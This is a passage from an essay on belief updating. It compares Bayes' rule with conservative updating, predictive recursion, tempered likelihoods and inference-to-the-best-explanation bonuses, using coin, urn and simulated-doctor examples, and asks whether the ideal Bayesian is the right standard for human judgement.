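The average posterior is higher than the current belief when that belief is below 5/6, and lower when it is above. A learner who takes many small steps follows these averages and ends up at 5/6.

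The Bayesian's belief in the 1/4 hypothesis soon vanishes because its updates are large and they compound. Suppose it is almost certain of the 3/4 hypothesis. Heads cuts the small remaining belief in the 1/4 hypothesis to a third, and tails triples it. Three typical tosses, two heads and one tails, multiply that belief by 1/3 × 1/3 × 3, or 1/3. For a learner with a weight of 0.1, heads multiplies the belief by 0.93 and tails by 1.2. The same three tosses multiply it by 0.93 × 0.93 × 1.2, or about 1.05, so the belief in the 1/4 hypothesis recovers. Bervoets and colleagues note that the same mathematics appears in John Kelly's 1956 theory of investment, in which a gambler divides wealth among assets to maximize its long-run growth rate.

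The proof makes this argument general. It splits each change of belief into an average part and a random part, and shows that the random part becomes negligible as the weights shrink. For each hypothesis h, let q be the learner's belief in it. Let f be the average, over what really happens, of the probability that h gives to the outcome divided by the probability that the learner's whole mixture gives to it. A hypothesis gains belief on average if its f is above 1. The mixture's fit to the truth then improves at the rate

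Σ q × (f − 1)²,

which can't be negative. The fit stops improving only when f = 1 for every hypothesis in which the learner still has some belief.

Certainty is one such resting point, because a learner certain of a single hypothesis has nothing to compare it with. The last and hardest part of the proof shows that the learner can't settle at a resting point other than the best mixture. Some neglected hypothesis would have an f above 1 there, so even a tiny belief in it would grow. For example, when the learner is nearly certain of 3/4, f for the 1/4 hypothesis is 11/9.

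Statisticians already knew the rule as predictive recursion, a fast method that Michael Newton and colleagues introduced in 1998. The formula in *Consistency of a recursive estimate of mixing distributions* (2009) multiplies each belief by 1 + γ × (likelihood / predicted probability − 1), which is the conservative rule written differently. *Semiparametric inference in mixture models with predictive recursion marginal likelihood* (2011) credits Martin and Tokdar with a similar convergence result from 2009, which showed that the method approaches the best mixture even if no mixture is exactly right. Bervoets and colleagues apply the idea to a pattern that psychologists had treated as a bias.

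### How long it takes

The theorem describes what happens after infinitely many observations. In *Convergence rate for predictive recursion estimation of finite mixtures*, Martin (2011) proved that for a fixed, finite set of hypotheses, the method's error can eventually shrink nearly as fast as 1/√n, a standard rate in statistics, where n is the number of observations. But reaching that rate can take many observations, and the weights matter a great deal.

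Suppose a learner starts with equal belief in the two hypotheses about the coin and uses weights of 1/n. By a rough calculation that ignores random variation in the tosses, it would need around a million tosses to bring its predicted probability of heads within one percentage point of 2/3. With weights of 1/√n it would need only about 60, but it would react so strongly to each toss that random variation would become the main source of error. After 10,000 tosses, its prediction would still typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points.

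### Predicting well and knowing the truth

A learner can predict well without having found the truth. Bervoets and colleagues give two examples in which the learner wants to know which of two states is the true one. Suppose the learner is using a stream of high and low reports to judge whether a company is sound or failing. The company is sound, and two-thirds of the reports are high.

In the first example, the learner has the meaning of the reports backwards. It thinks that 10 per cent of reports are high if the company is sound and 90 per cent if it is failing. A Bayesian with this model becomes certain that the company is failing. The conservative learner ends with a probability of 7/24, or 29 per cent, that it is sound, which is too low but better than the Bayesian's zero.

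The other learner rightly takes high reports as a sign that the company is sound but trusts the reports too much, expecting 90 per cent of them to be high if the company is sound and 10 per cent if it is failing. With these expectations, the Bayesian correctly becomes certain that the company is sound, while the conservative learner's probability that it is sound settles at 17/24, or 71 per cent. In general, the conservative learner ends up with a more accurate belief about the state than the Bayesian only when the Bayesian fails to learn the true state.

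If both kinds of mistake are equally common, the Bayesian's average Brier score for the state of the company is 0.50, and the conservative learner's is 0.29. Conservative updating reduces the error from a bad model in these examples, but someone who ignored every report and always answered 50 per cent would do better still, with a score of 0.25.

The conservative learner predicts the reports perfectly in both cases, but for the wrong reason. It predicts as if the company switched at random between sound and failing from one report to the next.

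The same problem affects the example that Bervoets and colleagues use to introduce their result. Diet affects sleep, and both affect health, but the learner assumes that diet and sleep are independent. A mixture of hypotheses that each make this assumption can still reproduce the link. Suppose that under one hypothesis 90 per cent of people eat well and 90 per cent sleep well, independently, and under another both figures are 10 per cent. In an equal mixture, 82 per cent of those who eat well also sleep well, compared with 18 per cent of those who eat badly.

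Bervoets and colleagues write that their learner "successfully converges to the correct causal model". This claim goes further than the theorem, which covers only predictions. The learner would correctly expect people who eat well to sleep well, but none of its hypotheses would imply that changing a person's diet would change their sleep.

### Tempering the likelihood

Another way to underreact is to raise the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, often called the learning rate. Statisticians call this generalised Bayes. With a learning rate of 0.4, a heads multiplies the odds by 3^0.4, or about 1.55, instead of 3.

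This does not help with the coin. After the same 90 tosses, the odds in favour of 3/4 are 3¹², or about 530,000 to 1, instead of 200 trillion to 1. The learner becomes certain of the same hypothesis, only more slowly. Bervoets and colleagues prove that generalised Bayes ends up with the same beliefs as Bayes' rule, provided the learning rate does not shrink towards zero. So learning more slowly is not enough. The conservative rule helps because it takes a share of the change in probability, whereas generalised Bayes takes a share of the change in log odds.

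Generalised Bayes repairs a different failure, in which the Bayesian does not find a good hypothesis even though one is available. Grünwald and van Ommen produced this failure in a simple simulation in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014). For each data point they tossed a fair coin. On heads, they drew x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to random noise around 0. On tails, they set both x and y to exactly 0. The best prediction of y is therefore 0 for every x.

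The Bayesian could choose among polynomials of every degree from 0, a flat line, to 50. It gave the flat line a substantial prior probability, but after 100 points it favoured complicated curves and predicted badly. In related experiments, it moved towards more complex models with more data. When Grünwald and van Ommen left out the points at exactly 0, it did well. Those points lie on the correct line, but they cause the bad predictions because the model assumes that y is equally noisy everywhere. A collection of complicated curves that agree near x = 0 and spread out elsewhere can imitate noise that varies with x, even though each curve predicts y poorly.

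Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, uses the data to choose the learning rate. It chose about 0.4 here, and the predictions became good again. Choosing the rate by ordinary Bayesian methods worked much less well. Grünwald and van Ommen add that standard Bayes is fine when predictions are scored by the logarithm of the probability given to each outcome, and that how often the problem arises in real data is not yet known.

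Tempering can also reduce overconfidence. When the model is misspecified, the width of the posterior doesn't show how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. A lower learning rate widens the posterior, but Jewson notes that a single rate can't generally give the right width for every quantity in the model.

### Constant weights and overreaction

If the conservative learner's weight stays constant instead of shrinking, its belief may never settle. For the coin, it can keep moving up and down around 5/6. Bervoets and colleagues prove that the smaller the constant weight, the more time the learner spends near the best mixture. With a weight of 0.1, a rough calculation suggests that its predictions would typically miss 2/3 by about four percentage points, half the Bayesian's permanent error of eight.

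However, the weight has to be small enough. In the coin example, if it is above about 0.35, the compounding described earlier makes the learner certain of 3/4, just like the Bayesian, so being only slightly conservative would bring no lasting benefit.

A learner may also react more to some observations than to others, as in confirmation bias. If its weights keep shrinking but it always gives heads a third more weight than tails, it ends up predicting heads with probability 8/11 (about 0.73), which is still more accurate than 3/4. If it gives heads three times as much weight as tails, it ends up predicting heads with probability 3/4.

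Overreaction, a weight above 1, offers no such protection. Suppose the two hypotheses are that a coin has a 9/10 or a 1/10 chance of landing heads, and the learner starts with equal belief in each. After one heads, Bayes' rule raises belief in the first hypothesis to 90 per cent. A learner with a weight of 2 would move twice as far, to 130 per cent, which is not a probability. Bervoets and colleagues simulated such a learner by keeping its beliefs between 1 and 99 per cent, and those beliefs swung wildly without settling.

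### A Bayesian who considers the mixtures

Bervoets and colleagues accept the objection that the Bayesian in these comparisons had too few hypotheses. A Bayesian who thought the chance of heads could be anything between 1/4 and 3/4 would learn that it is 2/3. They say that in the long run their own learner behaves like a Bayesian who considers every mixture and whose prior gives some probability to mixtures near the best one.

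The better-specified Bayesian would also learn faster. After 10,000 tosses, its estimate would typically be off by about half a percentage point, compared with 1.3 points for the conservative learner with weights of 1/√n. Counting heads would do as well as the better-specified Bayesian. In an earlier version of the paper, Bervoets and colleagues acknowledged that counting would work in their setting, but said that it is no use when the learner gets only one observation.

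So the result shows that a conservative learner can get some of the benefit of a richer model without having to think of it, not that Bayes' rule is at fault. Being conservative can save a lot of work. With ten hypotheses, the conservative learner keeps track of ten numbers, while a Bayesian who considered only mixtures of those hypotheses whose shares are multiples of 10 per cent would have to keep track of 92,378.

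Newton and colleagues originally proposed predictive recursion as a quick approximation to a Bayesian with a prior over mixtures. *Stochastic Approximation and Newton's Estimate of a Mixing Distribution* (2011) explains that the two agree after one observation but can differ later. Predictive recursion does significantly better than the Bayesian in one of the paper's examples and significantly worse in another.

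One can also describe the conservative learner as a Bayesian with a peculiar model. It updates exactly as Bayes' rule requires if each hypothesis gives an outcome the probability

(1 − γ) × the learner's current prediction + γ × the original hypothesis's probability.

This Bayesian thinks its current prediction is mostly right and that the hypotheses differ only slightly from it. But the model changes after every observation, so no one could have written it down beforehand as a fixed set of beliefs about the world.

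Adding hypotheses does not always solve the problem, either. Jewson agrees that a better-specified model would remove many problems, but warns that even very complex models can be misspecified. A Bayesian who has added every mixture is still wrong if the truth is not among them. The conservative learner then does no better, because it too can only reach the best mixture.

### Do people underreact in the right way?

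The theorem would matter more for human judgement if people updated as it requires. Bervoets and colleagues rely on Daniel Benjamin's 2019 review of experiments on belief updating, which reports that people underreact more as the number of observations grows. The chart experiment by Kim and colleagues is an extreme case, in which people hardly distinguished a huge study from a small survey.

This fits a shrinking weight, but it is not strong evidence for one. People can underreact to a large sample as a whole without giving the hundredth observation less weight than the tenth. Even a constant weight can produce the same pattern. After seeing one heads, a learner with a constant weight of 0.5 has changed its log odds by 46 per cent of the amount Bayes' rule requires. After eight heads in a row, it has changed them by 41 per cent of the required amount. Most experiments also show people far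 too few observations to reveal whether their weights approach zero, or how fast.

The result also depends on whether people underreact in probabilities or in log odds. Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to change their beliefs as much as a Bayesian would after one. If that holds at every stage, people are tempering the likelihood, and with a misspecified model they would end up where the Bayesian does. If the estimate is instead applied to a single toss from equal belief, it corresponds to a weight between about 0.2 and 0.5 in the conservative rule. In the coin example, some people in that range would stay near the mixture, and others would become certain of 3/4.

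The bead experiments by Ashinoff and colleagues suggest another pattern, in which people discount both their old belief and the new evidence. With the weights from their simulation, a person watching the coin would make predictions that centre near 2/3 but vary so much that their typical error is about as large as the Bayesian's.

People easily meet one of the theorem's requirements, because it allows random mistakes in calculating the Bayesian posterior as long as they average out to zero. The weight can depend on what the learner has already seen, but the theorem does not cover every learner who chooses the weight after seeing the new observation, as people do when they dismiss evidence they dislike. It also does not cover cases where the learner's actions affect the data, such as those Esponda and colleagues study.

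In most of the experiments behind these findings, including Edwards's with poker chips, the model was correct. Epstein et al. (2010) showed in *Non-Bayesian Learning* that a conservative learner with a correct model still reaches the truth if it sets its weights before seeing each observation. But it reaches the truth more slowly than a Bayesian, so underreacting didn't help participants. Whether underreacting helps them outside the laboratory depends on how wrong their hypotheses are, and on whether some mixture of those hypotheses is closer to the truth than the best single one.

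## Giving extra credit to the best explanation

Conservative learners change their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. People may also change them more than it requires when one hypothesis explains the evidence especially well. If the street is wet in the morning, most people conclude that it rained overnight, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation. In *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, Douven (2020) defends a version of this reasoning for probabilities, which adds a bonus to the probability that Bayes' rule gives the best explanation. In his simulations, learners who use the bonus become confident of the truth sooner than Bayesians, and simulated doctors who use it save more patients. The bonus does not make learners more accurate on average, because the Bayesians in these simulations have the correct prior. The doctors do better because they act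 sooner, which a Bayesian could also do without changing any beliefs.

### Adding the bonus

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen sketched the rule in 1989 in order to criticise it. It starts like Bayes' rule, by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood. It then adds a bonus c to the hypothesis that best explains the data and rescales, so that the new probability of a hypothesis H is

[P(H) × P(D | H) + bonus for H] / (the same quantity summed over all hypotheses).

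If two hypotheses explain the data equally well, they share the bonus. If c is 0, the rule is Bayes' rule.

Suppose a coin's chance of heads could be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, with all eleven values equally likely at first. Douven, following van Fraassen, counts the value closest to the share of heads so far as the best explanation. After one heads, that share is 1, so a chance of 1 gets the bonus. If the next toss is tails, the share falls to 0.5, so a chance of 0.5 gets the bonus. The table shows the results with a bonus of 0.05.

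| Chance of heads | Start | After heads: Bayes | After heads: bonus | After heads and tails: Bayes | After heads and tails: bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 9% | 8% | 15% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 16% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 9% | 18% | 26% | 0% | 0% |

The bonus goes to the hypothesis that best explains all the tosses so far, not just the latest one. Pettigrew (2021), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, points out that this makes no difference to a Bayesian, who gets the same answer by taking the data one at a time or all at once. It matters a great deal under the bonus rule, because a coin that always lands tails would best explain the second toss alone, even though the first toss had already ruled that coin out.

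Taken literally, the rule can also give a positive probability to a hypothesis that the data have refuted. After 20 heads and one tails, the share of heads is 0.952, which is closer to 1 than to 0.9. The bonus then gives a probability of at least 5 per cent to the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads, even though the one tails rules it out.

### Reaching the truth sooner

Douven simulated 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses for each possible coin and recorded when each rule first gave the true value a probability above 90 per cent. With a bonus of 0.05, the bonus rule most often did so around the 100th toss, whatever the coin, while Bayes' rule mostly did so well after that. For a coin that always lands heads, Douven reports 14 tosses with the bonus and 23 without it. (A direct calculation gives 12 and 22.) The bonus rule was also faster at reaching 90 per cent and staying there. At least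 one of these two differences was statistically significant for every coin except those with a 0.1 or 0.9 chance of heads.

But the bonus often goes to a false hypothesis. If a fair coin is tossed ten times, the chance of exactly five heads is about 25 per cent, so after the tenth toss a false hypothesis usually gets the bonus. For most coins, the bonus rule had a slightly worse average Brier score than Bayes' rule, though the differences were not statistically significant.

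The simulation used each coin equally often, exactly as the prior assumed, so no rule can have a better expected Brier score across all eleven coins than Bayes' rule, and no significance test is needed to show this. Unlike the bonus rule, Bayes' rule also guarantees that when someone with this prior first becomes 90 per cent sure of some value, that value is the true one at least 90 per cent of the time.

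Pettigrew doubts that this way of measuring speed means much. Someone could ignore the first nine tosses and, after the tenth, become certain that the coin's chance of heads equals the share of heads so far. If this person ever finds the truth, they find it at the tenth toss, far sooner than under either of the other rules. But with a fair coin, they become permanently certain of something false about three times out of four.

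Pettigrew also describes later simulations in which Douven compared the two rules' Brier scores at five points between 100 and 1,000 draws. For every hypothesis, the bonus rule was more likely to have the better score at each point. But when it had the worse score, the gap was much larger, so Bayes' rule still had the better average.

Overconfidence can produce this pattern. Suppose an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening. One forecaster says 80 per cent and another says 90. When the event happens, the overconfident forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.04. When it does not, the overconfident forecaster has the worse score, 0.81 against 0.64. The overconfident forecaster scores better four times out of five but has the worse average, 0.17 against 0.16.

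Douven thinks it is reasonable to care about being more accurate most of the time. Pettigrew compares this to taking a drug that is equally likely to help very slightly, help slightly or do terrible harm. The drug helps two times out of three, but that is a poor reason to take it.

### Doctors who have to be 90 per cent sure

Douven accepts that one cannot say in the abstract how much accuracy to give up for speed, so he built a simulation in which both matter. Doctors in an intensive care unit must work out which of eleven conditions a patient has. They receive one test result at a time, and, as with the coins, each condition implies a different chance of a positive result. The patient's risk of dying rises over time and with a wrong treatment, and falls with the right one. Doctors treat the patient as soon as they are more than 90 per cent sure of a condition.

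Each simulation began with 200 doctors. Fifty used Bayes' rule, 50 used the bonus rule, and the rest used one of two related rules that adjust each hypothesis's probability by a measure of how well it explains the data. The size of the bonus varied at random from doctor to doctor. After each doctor had treated 100 patients, the half whose patients had the best survival rates stayed on and were copied, and the cycle repeated for 100 generations.

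In 100 such simulations, no Bayesian survived to the last generation. The bonus rule was the most common survivor, with an average bonus of only about 0.01. Its users' patients had an average survival probability of 87.3 per cent, compared with 87.1 and 87.2 per cent for the two related rules. Larger bonuses did badly, and in many simulations users of the bonus rule died out before selection had made their bonuses small enough. Douven expected to find some version of the simulation in which the Bayesians won, but never found one.

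But all the doctors had to wait until they were 90 per cent sure, and this put the Bayesians at a disadvantage. Suppose a patient's risk of dying is now 40 per cent. The right treatment would halve it to 20 per cent and a wrong one would raise it to 70. A Bayesian who is 70 per cent sure of the condition expects immediate treatment to leave a risk of

0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 70% = 35%.

If the risk without treatment would rise to 70 per cent by the time the doctor was 90 per cent sure, the right treatment would then leave a risk of 35 per cent and a wrong one 85 per cent. Weighted by the doctor's confidence, the average risk would be 40 per cent. A Bayesian trying to save the patient would treat now, but the simulation did not allow this. The bonus made other doctors surer than they should have been, so they reached the threshold sooner. Selection could adjust the size of the bonus but not the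 threshold.

Pettigrew makes this objection to another of Douven's contests, in which players raise a hand when they are more than 90 per cent sure of a hypothesis. In a simplified version, a player gains a point for being right and loses one for being wrong. A Bayesian who wanted points would raise a hand when more than 50 per cent sure.

Douven chose the threshold because studies of doctors suggest that they wait until they are sufficiently sure before treating. But he also notes that, on the best-supported account, the threshold depends on the expected benefit of treatment, so it would be lower for patients who are getting worse quickly. His simulation does show that if doctors must follow a fixed threshold that is too high, a small bonus can save lives. The bonus makes up for a bad rule about when to act, without adding any information about which condition a patient has.

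### Coins seen in dim light

The bonus seems to help much more when learners are unsure what they have seen. Bayesians often handle such cases with a rule proposed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that a coin landed heads works out the posteriors given heads and given tails, then averages them with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Trpin and Pellert, in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Uncertain Evidential Situations*, compared this rule with a version that adds a bonus of 0.1 to the best explanation. They ran 55,000 simulations with the eleven coins, five levels of lighting and up to 1,500 tosses.

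| | Jeffrey's rule | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| First became 95% sure of the true value | 16% | 49% |
| First became 95% sure of a false value | 24% | 30% |
| Never became 95% sure | 60% | 20% |
| Average Brier score after 100 tosses | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Average Brier score after 1,000 tosses | 1.06 | 0.02 |

These Brier scores add up the squared errors for all eleven hypotheses, so they can exceed 1. Someone who kept the starting probabilities throughout would score 0.91, so the learners who used Jeffrey's rule ended up less accurate than if they had ignored every toss. This can't happen on average to a Bayesian with the right prior and model, so something must have been wrong with how these learners used the evidence.

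One mistake the simulated learners made was to be equally sure of what they saw in a given light, whatever they had expected. Suppose a person thinks that a coin has a 95 per cent chance of landing heads, and a dim glimpse favours heads by 4 to 1. The person should end up about 99 per cent sure that it landed heads. The learners instead became 80 per cent sure, so a glimpse that favoured heads lowered their confidence in heads. Trpin and Pellert found that, with a coin that always landed heads, the learners stopped learning once they expected heads 80 per cent of the time, and never became more than about 30 per cent sure of the coin's true bias.

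A better Bayesian would treat each glimpse as data. If glimpses are right 80 per cent of the time, a coin that always lands heads will look like heads 80 per cent of the time, and a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads will look like heads 74 per cent of the time. After 50 glimpses that all look like heads, this Bayesian would be about 98 per cent sure that the coin always lands heads.

The simulated learners also underestimated their own eyesight. The side they thought more likely was always the side that had come up, no matter how dim the light was. The learners didn't know this, but the bonus rule made use of it by awarding the bonus according to how often each side had seemed more likely. A Bayesian who knew that the glimpses were always right could have treated them as certain.

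Trpin and Pellert also tried 100 coins, half of them fair and most of the others nearly fair, and told the learners this. The bonus rule then did slightly worse than Jeffrey's rule after 100 tosses, with a Brier score of 0.54 against 0.48, but much better after 1,000. The first value to reach a probability of 95 per cent was false in 47 per cent of the simulations under the bonus rule, compared with 3 per cent under Jeffrey's rule.

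*Testing Abductions From Uncertain Evidence*, a later study by Dellsén and Trpin, made the learners' confidence realistic, so that an observation held with 90 per cent confidence was right 90 per cent of the time. Its learners accepted a conclusion outright instead of assigning probabilities. Some trusted every observation and some ignored the uncertain ones. A more cautious group accepted a conclusion only if it followed from the best explanation no matter which uncertain observations they counted. The cautious learners scored highest with ten tosses and seven possible coins, but the bolder ones often did better with only three possible coins. The study compared these learners with each other but not with a Bayesian.

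### Learners who average their opinions

In 2017 Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers simulated groups of learners who each tossed their own copy of a coin. After updating on their own tosses, the learners averaged their probabilities with those of learners with close enough opinions, then tossed again. According to Pettigrew, for nearly every coin some combination of a bonus and averaging was more accurate than Bayes' rule with any amount of averaging.

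Pettigrew objects that a Bayesian would not average other people's opinions with their own. Suppose a coin has either a 3/4 or a 1/4 chance of landing heads, and two people who initially think these equally likely each see a different toss land heads. Each becomes 75 per cent sure that the chance is 3/4. Averaging their opinions leaves them at 75 per cent, but the two heads together should make them 90 per cent sure. A bonus can make up for some of the evidence that averaging wastes, because it makes everyone more confident.

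A Bayesian would work out from the other person's opinion what that person must have seen. For people who have the same prior, Pettigrew suggests a shortcut: multiply their probabilities, take the appropriate root and rescale. This works if they share their probabilities for every combination of coin and tosses. If they share only their opinions about the coin, as in the simulation, the shortcut gives 75 per cent again in this example.

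### Do people reason this way?

Douven and Schupbach (2015), in *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism*, looked for signs of the bonus in an experiment with 26 people. Participants saw two urns, one with 30 black and 10 white balls, the other with 15 black and 25 white. The experimenter chose an urn by tossing a coin and drew ten balls from it without putting any back. After each draw, participants rated how well each urn explained the balls drawn so far and said how likely it was that the first urn had been chosen.

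The correct Bayesian probabilities explained 83 per cent of the variation in participants' answers. Adding their ratings of the two explanations raised this to 90 per cent. But the ratings may not have caused the answers, because a person who already thinks the first urn was chosen will probably also call it a good explanation.

Douven and Schupbach then replaced the ratings with formulas for how well a hypothesis explains data, such as the logarithm of P(D | H)/P(D). The formulas also improved the predictions, but by less than the ratings did. They don't depend on what participants said, but they are calculated from the same probabilities as the Bayesian answer. They could improve the fit simply because people's answers deviate nonlinearly from the Bayesian answer, as Edwards found when his participants were too cautious.

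Douven reports that participants who gave more weight to explanation tended to be more accurate than those who gave it less. As with Edwards's poker chips, nobody could expect to beat the correct Bayesian answer. If most participants updated too little, as people usually do in such tasks, extra weight on the better explanation would have moved them closer to that answer.

### A bet that loses either way

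Van Fraassen objected that someone who applies the bonus can be led to accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, which philosophers call a Dutch book. He learned this argument from the philosopher David Lewis.

Suppose an urn holds either two violet balls and one green or two green and one violet, with equal probability, and a person will draw one ball. Whichever urn it is, the ball has a 2/3 chance of being the majority colour. After a violet ball, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 2/3 that most of the balls are violet. With a bonus of 1/6, the probability is

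(1/2 × 2/3 + 1/6) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4.

After seeing a green ball, the person becomes 75 per cent sure that most are green. So the person gives the ball a 2/3 chance of being the majority colour before the draw and a 3/4 chance after it, whatever its colour.

Before the draw, a bookmaker who knows this can buy a bet from the person for £8, which the person considers fair. The bet pays £12 if the ball is the majority colour. After the draw, the bookmaker sells the bet back for £9, which now seems fair to the person. The person has lost £1 whatever the urn contains. A Bayesian would have bought the bet back for £8 and lost nothing.

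Douven replies that a possible loss does not make a rule irrational if the rule's benefits outweigh it. People eat in restaurants, for example, even though it costs more than cooking at home, because they get something in return. He adds that people who think ahead before betting can avoid the loss even if they do not follow Bayes' rule.

Pettigrew agrees that the risk of meeting such a bookmaker is not enough to condemn a rule. He relies instead on a 1976 theorem about decisions in general. It shows that if people will act on their later beliefs, their present beliefs should lead them to expect the best choices from updating by Bayes' rule. Suppose a person sees a violet ball drawn and is then offered a bet that costs £7 and pays £10 if most of the balls are violet. With the bonus, the person values the bet at £7.50 and takes it. But according to the person's beliefs before the draw, the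 bet is worth only £6.67 after a violet ball, so taking it loses 33p on average.

### Arguments from accuracy

Similar arguments use accuracy instead of money. After a violet ball, the person's original beliefs imply a 2/3 chance that most of the balls are violet. Reporting 2/3 gives an expected Brier score of 0.222, while reporting 3/4 gives a worse one, 0.229. For any prior and any proper scoring rule, people expect to be most accurate if they plan to follow Bayes' rule.

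Douven objects that the theorem covers only expected accuracy after the next update, judged by beliefs that the person is about to give up, so another rule might still be more accurate in fact or in the long run. Pettigrew answers the point about the long run with a version of the theorem that adds up accuracy over a series of updates. Bayes' rule still has the highest expected accuracy, whether most of the weight goes to next week or to the distant future. As for accuracy in fact, he says that people care about what they expect because they do not know what will happen. Someone with a headache wants less actual pain, and so takes the pill that they expect to relieve the most.

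Another argument does not rely on expectations at all. The person in the urn example says 2/3 before the draw and 3/4 after it. Someone who said 17/24, or about 0.708, both times would have a better total Brier score in every case:

| | 2/3, then 3/4 | 17/24 both times |
|---|---|---|
| The ball is the majority colour | 0.174 | 0.170 |
| The ball is not the majority colour | 1.007 | 1.003 |

Pettigrew reports a theorem that, for any prior combined with a non-Bayesian plan for updating, some other prior combined with Bayes' rule is more accurate overall, whatever turns out to be true. If someone already plans to follow Bayes' rule, no other combination of prior and plan is guaranteed to be more accurate overall.

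The theorem does not imply that people should keep their prior and switch to Bayes' rule. In the example, saying 2/3 both times is best on average, but when the ball is the majority colour, it scores worse than the bonus rule (0.222 against 0.174).

### What a Bayesian would need to know

The bonus can help someone with a bad prior because it gives more weight to the data and less to the prior. Suppose someone believes that the mostly violet urn has a 20 per cent chance of being used, when the true figure is 50. After a violet ball, the correct probability that most are violet is 67 per cent. This person would arrive at 33 per cent using Bayes' rule and 53 per cent with a bonus of 1/6. After a green ball the bonus makes the person slightly less accurate, but over many draws it improves the average Brier score from 0.302 to 0.262. A Bayesian with the right prior would score 0.222.

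In Douven's simulations the prior was already correct, so the bonus could not have supplied missing knowledge about the coins or the patients. Douven once suggested that a person could get the same answers as the bonus rule by following Bayes' rule from a different prior. Pettigrew shows that, in the urn example, this person would have to believe that an urn with two violet balls out of three yields a violet ball 75 per cent of the time. The bonus therefore amounts to a false belief about the urn. A small bonus was useful to the doctors because delay was dangerous, and a Bayesian would take that danger into account when deciding when to treat.

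*Assessing inference to the best explanation posteriors* (De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes, 2025) compared Bayes' rule with several methods that use explanation, in a simulated asset market. The simulated traders followed four strategies, and each method had to estimate two features of one strategy from the resulting prices. The comparison covered 289 combinations of these features, all treated as equally likely at first. One of the explanation-based methods was the most accurate in 15 of 20 tests, and Bayes' rule was the most accurate in three.

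The winning method multiplies the likelihood by the Bayesian posterior and rescales. When all the hypotheses start out equally likely, this is the same as squaring the likelihood, which counts every piece of evidence twice. Tempering the likelihood does the opposite and gives the evidence less weight.

Squaring the likelihood would normally make a learner overconfident, but for each true combination De Pretis and colleagues used only the most likely observation instead of drawing evidence at random. Suppose a coin has either a 70 or a 30 per cent chance of heads, and a learner always sees the most likely result of ten tosses, which is seven heads for a 70 per cent coin and three for a 30 per cent coin. After seven heads, a Bayesian who thinks the result is random is 97 per cent sure of the right answer, and a learner who squares the likelihood is 99.9 per cent sure. The learner who squares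 is closer to the truth every time, though a Bayesian who knew how the result had been chosen would be certain.

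## Should the ideal Bayesian be the standard for human judgement?

In most of the cases so far, a Bayesian with a better prior or a richer model would have matched or beaten the people and simple rules that did well. Whether this justifies keeping the ideal Bayesian as the standard depends on what the standard is for. Psychologists have used it to grade people's answers, to advise people on how to reason and to describe how they do reason. Critics object that nobody can meet it outside simple problems, and they propose standards that account for a person's environment or the time and effort that thinking takes.

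### Grading answers, giving advice and describing people

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains these three uses with an example from arithmetic. The standard for a correct sum is Giuseppe Peano's axioms. Nobody would teach those axioms to a child who struggles with addition, and nobody thinks children add by deriving sums from them. Good teaching methods also differ between children and adults, although the right answers are the same.

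Bayes' rule could likewise give the right answer and still be poor advice. In the experiment by Juslin and colleagues, students rarely found the exact answer to problems stated in probabilities, even with the rule in front of them. A cruder method that people can carry out may serve them better.

Bayes' rule partly describes how people judge. In *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014) showed 24 people a row of dots that stood for children in a courtyard. One child had thrown a ball, and participants had to use where it landed to work out which one. They relied more on the ball's position when the throw was short, and therefore accurate, and when the children were widely spread out. Bayes' rule requires both adjustments, but participants generally found the right child less often than an ideal Bayesian would have. The model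 that best fitted their choices applied Bayes' rule to a slightly inaccurate estimate of the row and included random variation in the choices.

How well people score also depends on what researchers measure. People seem nearly perfect at pointing to a target and poor at choosing between gambles. In 2013, Jarvstad and colleagues tested the same people on both kinds of task and found that researchers had been scoring the two differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, people do well at both by the standards usually applied to movement, and badly at both by the standards usually applied to gambles.

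### When nobody can list the possibilities

Savage thought his theory was binding only in small worlds. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken literally, the first asks a person to consider everything that might happen and then choose a plan for their whole life. Savage called this ridiculous and thought nobody could plan even a picnic this way. People have to work with a simplified problem that lumps many possibilities together, and the best choice in that problem may not be the best in the full one.

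Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, uses "uncertainty" for situations in which nobody can know all the possible future states and their consequences. He argues that the assumptions of rational choice theory fail in these situations, but that people can still make good decisions with simple rules.

A Bayesian can add a hypothesis called "something else", but must then specify how probable the data would be if that hypothesis were true. Suppose a doctor gives one disease a probability of 60 per cent, another 35 per cent and "something else" 5 per cent. A patient has a rare symptom that occurs in 2 per cent of people with the first disease and 1 per cent of people with the second. If "something else" produces the symptom 1 per cent of the time, its probability falls to 3 per cent. If it produces the symptom 50 per cent of the time, its probability rises to 62 per cent.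 The doctor cannot choose between a symptom rate of 1 per cent and one of 50 per cent without knowing what the "something else" is.

The doctor could report the whole range, from 3 to 62 per cent. But the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that people who reason with ranges lose another guarantee of the standard theory, that free information never makes a person worse off on average.

The same ignorance affects simple rules. A doctor who can't list the possible diseases also doesn't know how often the best cue will point to the right one. Past cases can help the doctor estimate this, but they can also help a Bayesian set a prior. Outside a small world, neither Bayes' rule nor any other rule has the guarantee that Bayes' rule has inside one.

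### Too much to know and too much to calculate

Someone who fully obeys the theory must also know everything that follows logically from what they already know, a requirement that philosophers call logical omniscience. Savage's example of betting on a remote digit of π is awkward for the theory because the digit follows from the definition of π. The theory therefore requires a probability of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine, even though it seems sensible to give each of the ten a probability of 10 per cent.

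Savage asked whether the theory could account for the effort that thinking takes. He suspected that this would lead to a paradox but couldn't prove it. One difficulty is that deciding whether a calculation is worth the effort also takes effort, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision.

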